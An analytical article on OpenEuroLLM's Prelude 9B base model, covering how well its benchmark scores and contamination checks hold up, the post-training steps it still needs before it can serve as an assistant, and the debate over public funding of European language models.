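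Qwen3.5 9B is the strongest of the named competitors, and Alibaba has published its weights but not its training data. Prelude matched or beat it on a few German tests, including CoQA, but scored clearly lower on average. A lack of German text can hardly be the main reason, since German is one of the European languages with the most text. The main reason may be that Qwen3.5 was trained on more tokens. Alibaba used about 36 trillion for the previous generation, Qwen3, compared with ten trillion for Prelude.

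If Qwen3.5 is clearly better in German but only level with Prelude across all languages, Prelude is probably better in some of the others. These are most likely smaller European languages, which make up a larger share of Prelude's training text than of most global models'. This would be the best argument for using Prelude, but it is a guess, because the German and multilingual results come from different sets of tests. Comparing the two models language by language on the same benchmark would show whether it is right.

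OpenEuroLLM ranks Prelude among the strongest open models evaluated in the multilingual tests, but in English it claims only that Prelude is "broadly competitive" with fully open models. That comparison leaves out Qwen3.5 and Llama, and the wording suggests that Prelude did not come first. The English result is somewhat disappointing for a model with so much English in its training text.

The consortium also warns that Prelude performs best in languages with plenty of text, and that readers shouldn't mistake fluency for accuracy. That mistake is easy to make in a small language, where a model that produces grammatical sentences at all may seem impressive.

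### How much the ranking proves

The OpenEuroLLM consortium says Prelude "ranks consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated" on multilingual benchmarks. This claim covers only the models and tests that the consortium chose. GeekRadar points out that the consortium also selected the models shown on the dashboard. One of the partners, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, leads the project's evaluation work.

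This is normal practice, and the choice looks reasonable. All the named competitors have between seven and nine billion parameters, and they include Qwen3.5, a strong competitor that the consortium could have left out. The comparison uses European languages, which Prelude is meant for, though it would presumably look very different in Chinese or Arabic. There is some evidence that OpenEuroLLM didn't pick the tests to make Prelude look good. In July 2025, long before it had any results for the model, OpenEuroLLM (2025) was already using Belebele to compare small models for individual languages.

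The larger problem is the average. An average over different tests gives the most influence to those on which the models differ most. The results that Bergmanis and colleagues published for two larger models, TildeOpen and Gemma 2, show how misleading this can be:

| Test | TildeOpen | Gemma 2 27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP | 99.0% | 95.7% | +3.3 |
| Belebele | 84.7% | 79.5% | +5.2 |
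| Translated MMLU | 59.9% | 69.3% | −9.4 |
| National school exams | 66.6% | 71.2% | −4.6 |
| Average | 77.6% | 78.9% | −1.4 |

Gemma 2 has a higher average than TildeOpen, although it wrote far worse Latvian. It leads by 9.4 points on MMLU and trails by only 3.3 on MultiBLiMP, but its error rate on MultiBLiMP is 4.3 percent, compared with TildeOpen's 1.0 percent. Prelude's tie with Qwen3.5 could hide a similar split, with one model ahead in grammar and the other in exam knowledge.

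Averages over languages can also hide a poor result in one language. If a model's score in one of 30 languages falls from 75 to 45 percent, its average falls by only one point. The model would be almost useless to speakers of that language, but its ranking might not change.

Some of the smallest languages don't affect the scores because the tests don't include them. Belebele has Maltese but not Irish, and Global MMLU and INCLUDE have neither. Global MMLU covers 13 of the 24 official EU languages. Such gaps are common in European testing. OpenGPT-X's *European LLM Leaderboard*, for example, has benchmarks in 21 European languages, but not in Irish, Maltese or Croatian. A model could therefore rank among the strongest on these tests while writing very poor Irish. Much of the available training text in Irish and Maltese is also machine-translated, so Prelude most needs testing in these two languages.

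Random error matters too when two models are close. For a test with *n* questions and a true success rate of *p*, the standard error is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

When a model answers 80 percent of Belebele's 900 questions correctly in one language, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the score is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. A one-point difference between two models in Estonian therefore means little. Averaging over many languages reduces the error, but less than one might expect, because the questions are the same in every language and a confusing one can affect all the scores.

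The claim is probably fair as worded, since a tie with Qwen3.5 9B on the multilingual average is enough to be "among the strongest". "Consistently" is harder to judge, because it should mean a high rank on each benchmark and in most languages, which an average doesn't show.

None of these benchmarks closely resembles office work. GeekRadar gives the example of a Norwegian admissions form, where a useful model has to get a deadline, an exception and the names of two very similar institutions right in one response. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions with four options can still fail at this.

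### Test questions in the training text

Benchmark questions are public, and people copy them into web pages, program code and research papers. If a question and its answer appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar questions.

Even a small amount can change a ranking. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them were in the training text. A model answers 60 percent of the new questions correctly and 95 percent of the ones it has seen:

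(900 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.95) ÷ 1,000 = 63.5%

The extra 3.5 points are more than the difference between many models of similar size.

Decontamination means finding and removing such overlap. A program usually looks for sequences of words, often around 8 to 13 in a row, that occur in both a test question and the training text. Developers can then delete the matching documents before training, which keeps the test complete, or drop the affected questions from the test, which also works for a model that has already been trained. The announcement mentions "decontaminated English benchmarks", which suggests that OpenEuroLLM removed questions, but it doesn't describe the method. The OpenEuroLLM account on Hugging Face also has a dataset called "contaminated-documents", presumably a list of training documents that overlap with tests.

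Cornelißen reports that OpenEuroLLM says it did not explicitly check the German tests for overlap with the training data. The announcement uses the word "decontaminated" only for English, so the multilingual, Norwegian and Finnish results may have the same weakness.

Contamination could have inflated Prelude's German scores, but it can affect every model in the comparison. If Prelude's training data contained more of the test questions than Qwen3.5's, its true deficit in German is larger than it appears, and if it contained fewer, the deficit is smaller. Outsiders can't find out which, because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3.5's training data. They can check the training data of Apertus and Olmo 3, which is public, and most of Prelude's.

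No one can fully check Prelude's training data for contamination until the annealing data is available, because developers often add practice questions at that stage. Practice material such as the instruction-style text in Nemotron-CC can also raise scores without contamination.

A search for matching words would also miss some of the overlap in German. If an English web page quotes a HellaSwag question and is in the sample that OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM translated for MultiSynt/MT, Prelude may have seen the question in German, but worded differently from the German test. To find such overlap, a search would have to compare meanings, as Idahl and colleagues did, which takes more computing and produces more false alarms.

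Belebele's passages come from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and a collection of children's books, so a large web collection could easily contain the English originals without the questions. The model would then have been trained on the passages but not the answers, which is a smaller advantage than training on leaked questions. A search that looks only for shared text would not distinguish the two cases.

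### Repeating the tests

OpenEuroLLM published its test program, oellm-eval, along with the scores. It also links to JudgeArena, which, judging by its name, has one language model compare the answers of others. Such comparisons are more useful for a chat model than for Prelude as it is now. People also need to check the results, since the human readers in the MultiSynt/MT experiments often disagreed with the automatic judge.

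Another of the consortium's programs, oellm-cli, shows how it organises testing on several supercomputers. A user names the models and a group of tests, and the program downloads both in advance, because the machines that run the tests usually have no internet access. OpenEuroLLM provides ready-made groups:

- Belebele in European languages, with five worked examples
- Global MMLU and the school mathematics test MGSM in EU languages
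- INCLUDE
- translation between English and other EU languages
- three tests of everyday reasoning: XWinograd, XCOPA and XStoryCloze

Each group fixes the number of worked examples, so all models get the same prompts. The program can compare finished results with the planned tests and rerun any that are missing. Without that check, a crashed Estonian test could leave one model with an average over fewer languages than the others. OpenEuroLLM may have used different settings for Prelude's published scores, so anyone trying to reproduce them would need the settings from the score dataset or oellm-eval.

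Oellm-cli uses *LM Evaluation Harness*, a widely used open-source program with public prompts that covers more than 60 benchmarks. The harness can build the lettered questions automatically, or have the model write an answer to the same question instead. Sharing a program removes many accidental differences between laboratories, but testers still have to use the same version and settings.

Repeating a benchmark takes little compute compared with training. Belebele in 30 languages has 27,000 questions. With five worked examples, each question takes about 1,200 tokens, for a total of 32 million. One of Leonardo's GPUs could process these in one to two hours at 40 percent efficiency, though Georgian would take far longer than any other language. A university group could check this part of the results in an afternoon, and test a few earlier checkpoints as well.

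The same tests could help explain the 80/20 data mix. OpenEuroLLM's list on Hugging Face includes two experimental models called "datamix-9b-80-20" and "datamix-9b-60-40". If the first number is the English share, comparing the two models' scores in small languages would show how much the higher share lowers them.

By 5 December 2026, nobody outside the consortium seemed to have published a comparable set of scores for the finished model, which had been out for only two or three days. birgermoell's tests cover long contexts and a chat model made from an earlier checkpoint, so they can't confirm the benchmark results. In July, OpenEuroLLM still described its own evaluation as ongoing. A fuller evaluation report, covering multilingual and regulatory questions, is due on 31 January 2028, according to the project's list of results.

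## What the base model needs before it can be used

Prelude isn't ready for ordinary users, despite its good benchmark scores. In its announcement, OpenEuroLLM warns that it has not instruction-tuned the model, aligned it (trained it to behave as its developers and users intend) or safety-filtered it. The consortium advises against using Prelude for high-stakes decisions, or as a chatbot without further training and safety measures.

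Prelude has not been trained to refuse requests. If someone asks for help with a burglary, the model continues the text as it would any other. Its knowledge ends in late 2025, and it can't search the web or use other software. If an office asks about a law passed in spring 2026, the model may fluently describe the old rules or make up new ones.

Like any base model, Prelude may also continue a question instead of answering it. If a tenant types, "My landlord won't repair the heating. What can I do?", it may add "I have written to him twice. Thanks in advance for any advice", as the writer of a forum post might.

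### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a study of Finnish post-training from the University of Turku, describes SFT as training on prompt-response pairs with the ordinary language-modelling objective. A template adds markers that show where the user's message ends and the response begins. Developers often compute the loss only on the response. In the tenant's case, training would raise the probability of a reply such as "Write to your landlord and set a deadline", followed by a marker that ends the turn.

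SFT needs much less text than pretraining. According to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, OpenEuroLLM repeated this stage for the American model Olmo 3 7B with about 3.4 billion tokens, counting two passes through the data. That is about 0.03 percent of the text used to pretrain Prelude.

Preference training also uses bad responses. Each example has one request and two responses, with a label for the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses this loss:

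loss = −ln σ(β × (*d*_good − *d*_bad)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *d* is the change in the logarithm of a response's probability since preference training began, and β is a constant, often about 0.1. At the start, *d* is zero for both responses, so the loss is 0.69. If *d* is 2 for the good response and −3 for the bad one, and β is 0.1, the loss is 0.47.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer but much harder for advice to a tenant. Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, as Wolfe describes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*.

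The last stage, reinforcement learning, is a particular problem for open projects. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), an account of work on the Marin project, reports that the open-source tools are immature and there is little good public data. Some new laboratories buy closed datasets instead, but OpenEuroLLM would find that hard to reconcile with its promise to publish its data.

Developers can teach refusals during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) built a set of 502,818 examples in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Only 5,414 of them, about 1 percent, pair a harmful request with a safe response, but the researchers report that models trained on the set had a decisive advantage on safety tests.

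Developers then have to test whether the refusals work. They try harmful requests in many wordings, as well as harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. For Prelude, they would have to do this in about 35 languages, because a model that refuses a request in German may answer it in Maltese. Even good refusals can't stop a determined user, who can remove them by training the published weights further.

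Testers also need to know whether ordinary answers are any good. JudgeArena, the program OpenEuroLLM links to for this, has a language model give two answers scores *s*_A and *s*_B from 0 to 10. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, convert the scores into a probability that B is better:

P(B is better) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (*s*_B − *s*_A)))

Scores of 6 and 8 give 65 percent. On English requests, the best judges' agreement with human users was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People disagree a lot too, and the researchers reached just 0.2 when they judged 200 French and English examples themselves. Lushtaku and colleagues check a judge only in languages with at least 100 human comparisons, so its verdicts are hardest to verify in small languages.

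### Translated instructions and the share of English

Instruction data is mostly English, so OpenEuroLLM translated Dolci, the collection used to post-train Olmo 3. By May 2026, OpenEuroLLM had published 5.44 million translated rows for SFT and 3.26 million for DPO. It had also trained models on translated data: two versions of Olmo 3 7B, labelled 75 percent and 25 percent English, and a version of one of its own experimental 9B models, labelled 75 percent English.

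According to *qualitative completions*, an online viewer for the experiment, both Olmo runs used 2.87 million samples twice, but the version with less English took 5,398 steps instead of 3,998. Translated text takes more tokens, so the same number of samples fills more batches. If the percentages are shares of samples, a translated sample took about 85 percent more tokens than an English one. Prelude's tokenizer should reduce this difference in most European languages, though not in Georgian if the model uses version 1.

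The viewer shows answers from both versions side by side in Czech, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Swedish. It doesn't give quality scores, so the experiment has established the extra cost of using less English but not whether the answers improve.

Other studies suggest that some text in other languages is worth including. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, ran 220 fine-tuning experiments on models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics problems or on requests to call other software, and gave each language the same number of translated examples. Adding one other language to English usually helped:

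| Language tested | Share of comparisons in which adding a language helped | Median gain, mathematics | Median gain, calling software |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |
| The added language | 88% | 8.4 points | 9.3 points |
| Another language | 74% | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |

These experiments added text without removing any English. OpenEuroLLM kept the number of samples fixed, so more of one language meant less of another, and the results may not apply to OpenEuroLLM's setup. The experiments also included only one European language besides English, which was Spanish.

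A small language may not need much instruction data of its own. The model in *Got Compute, but No Data* became competitive at following Finnish instructions with a few hundred Finnish examples. Preference training in English helped somewhat in Finnish but did not give the best results. Whether so few examples would be enough for Irish or Maltese depends on how well Prelude learned those languages in pretraining.

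Translation can also produce answers that no longer follow their instructions. If an English example asks for two sentences that begin with T, the translated answer will probably break the rule, and a model trained on it learns to ignore such requests. *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) measured this effect in four language models. Training on directly translated data made the models' answers more similar to reference answers, but lowered their accuracy on a test of following exact instructions by 29.8 percent compared with versions without this training. OpenEuroLLM's translated data could have the same weakness unless the consortium corrected these cases.

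Writing new examples in each language avoids this error but not others. Baiamonte and colleagues had a model write instructions with precise constraints, and human readers rated only 72 percent of the Italian examples as good. Some answers broke the constraints, and some instructions lacked information needed to answer them.

### An early chat model

The first experiments in turning Prelude into an assistant are already public. The chat model that birgermoell tested on hidden passwords was built from an unfinished checkpoint and has had only supervised fine-tuning. birgermoell published it from a personal account but describes it as the first stage of an OpenEuroLLM experiment, so it may not be an outsider's work.

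| Training data | Examples | Share | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 | 920,552 | 69.1% | General instructions, including mathematics and code, mostly in English |
| EuroBlocks | 161,644 | 12.1% | Synthetic instructions in several languages, mostly European |
| Nemotron-v2 | 250,000 | 18.8% | Mathematics in English |

The run took 14 hours and 36 minutes on 32 processors of the LUMI supercomputer, or about 470 processor hours. It stopped after about 60 percent of one pass through the data. Pretraining took roughly 1.2 million GPU hours by the earlier estimate. This kind of fine-tuning needs so much less compute that a small team could do it.

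On a multilingual set of 1,368 test examples, the chat model scored 63.2 percent for following instructions and 58.6 percent for answering questions from a given text, but 5.9 percent for reasoning and mathematics. Its overall score was 23.2 percent, which suggests that much of the set consisted of tasks it did badly on. Given 24 Swedish prompts, the model nearly always answered in Swedish, but a manual review found mistakes in facts, arithmetic and grammar, and answers that ignored exact requirements.

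The mathematics score is surprisingly low given that mathematics made up at least about 30 percent of the training examples, counting those in Tulu-3. One possible reason is that most of these examples were probably in English. The file that supplied the Nemotron-v2 examples also had a section that included Finnish, but birgermoell found that the training program had taken only the first 250,000 rows, all of which came before that section. The base checkpoint was also unfinished, so these results are a poor guide to what post-training can do with the final Prelude.

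birgermoell has not completed a safety evaluation and does not present the model as a finished assistant. A second version has had preference training with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need a copy of the starting model for comparison.

Companies may also care where the instruction data came from. Baiamonte and colleagues note that developers often publish datasets under open licences even though some of the answers were generated by proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose terms forbid using their output to train competitors. The researchers rejected 45 of the 59 datasets they considered because of their licences or origins, and they report that both Tulu-3 and EuroLLM's post-training data include material from proprietary models. A chat version of Prelude trained on such data could be harder for a company to approve than the base model.

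### The planned chat version and the 32B model

OpenEuroLLM said in its early December announcement that a post-trained version would follow "in the next few weeks". The announcement includes a placeholder for it called prelude-instruct, but doesn't describe its training data, languages or safety tests. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) lists instruction following, chat, reasoning and function calling (using other software) among the whole project's goals for post-training, so the first chat version of Prelude may not meet all of them. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is working on instruction tuning.

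The project page has only one sentence about the next model: "A 32B dense model is in its opening bars." This suggests that training has begun or is about to begin, but the consortium gives no release date, number of training tokens or list of languages. OpenEuroLLM's timetable requires the data for the final models by 31 July 2027 and the models by 31 January 2028. It doesn't name the 32B model, though that model is the obvious candidate.

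Training the 32B model on ten trillion tokens would take about 3.5 times as much computing as Prelude did, or roughly 4.2 million GPU hours on Leonardo at the same efficiency. The "over 10 million" hours that OpenEuroLLM received in December 2025 would be enough, but they also have to cover the project's other work. The model would stay below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk unless it was trained on more than about 52 trillion tokens. Its weights would take up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, making it much harder to run than Prelude.

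### Who can use Prelude now

Researchers can use the base model and its checkpoints without post-training, for example to study when a model learns Finnish grammar. OpenEuroLLM says the intermediate checkpoints are for this kind of research, not for deployment.

Developers who want to adapt a model to one language or field can also start now. An insurer could train Prelude to sort Czech letters into claims, complaints and cancellations. That system would need labelled letters and careful testing, but it wouldn't need to hold a conversation or know recent news. A publisher could train Prelude further on Latvian legal texts before training it to follow instructions. According to Cornelißen, the open training data is an advantage for companies that have to check where a model's data came from.

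A town that wants an assistant for residents should wait for Prelude's chat version or choose a model that already has one, such as EuroLLM or Apertus. The town could post-train Prelude itself, but it would also have to train the model to refuse certain requests and test that it does. Hospitals and courts should not rely on Prelude's output for decisions about people, and the coming chat version will not automatically change that.

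### Should the public pay for such models?

Supporters argue that public funding lets many organisations share the cost of a model. Nina Ökvist, who heads the language technology team at AI Sweden, sees the project as a chance for Sweden to build on an open foundation. AI Sweden adds that sharing datasets on European supercomputers avoids duplicated work. Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh makes a similar case for EuroLLM-22B, describing it as powerful enough for serious applications but small enough for universities and smaller organisations to run.

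The cost argument is stronger for large models than for Prelude. At an assumed €1.50 per GPU hour, the main training run would have cost about €1.8 million, which a large company could afford. The data, failed experiments and staff cost more and are easier to share. For example, a Latvian university can use the translated text without paying to translate it again.

Supporters also want Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers. André Martins of Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon calls EuroLLM-22B a step towards "strengthening Europe's sovereignty in AI". The University of Edinburgh warns that reliance on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta brings risks such as limited openness and uncertain availability. Open weights help with availability because a supplier can't withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, or raise its price. But Prelude still depends on foreign technology, since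 OpenEuroLLM trained it on American processors and based its architecture on a Chinese model.

One objection is that Europe is paying for the same thing several times. In its announcement of EuroLLM-22B, the University of Edinburgh lists OpenEuroLLM and Apertus as initiatives with the same aim. The European Commission also helped fund TildeOpen 30b, another multilingual base model without instruction tuning. EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM have reduced the overlap by building MultiSynt together, using computing time from EuroHPC JU, but they still train separate models of nearly the same size.

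Prelude would be hard to justify as only a European chatbot, because EuroLLM-22B was available a year earlier with a chat version. Research is a better justification, because Prelude comes with training data and checkpoints that EuroLLM has not published, and comparing models trained on different mixes can show which choices work. Apertus offers much of this too, so the case for Prelude depends on whether it adds languages, data or experiments that Apertus lacks.

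Another concern is how far Prelude trails the leading models. Feuer estimates that Marin's Snowball, a fully open mixture-of-experts model also trained on ten trillion tokens, is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That estimate doesn't apply directly to Prelude, but it shows how far behind a capable open project can be even after post-training. Jan Hajič, who coordinates OpenEuroLLM and supports public funding, acknowledges that the project still doesn't have enough computing time for its final models. More money would reduce this shortage, but it would also make the overlap between projects more expensive.

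Hosting and upkeep have no obvious funding either. Someone has to pay for the computers that answer users' requests, for security fixes and for updates to the model's knowledge. OpenEuroLLM's official list of results includes neither a hosted service nor updates after January 2028. The licence allows commercial use, so companies could offer these services for a fee, but they have the least reason to do so for languages with few paying users. Public money for upkeep would therefore matter most for Irish and Maltese.
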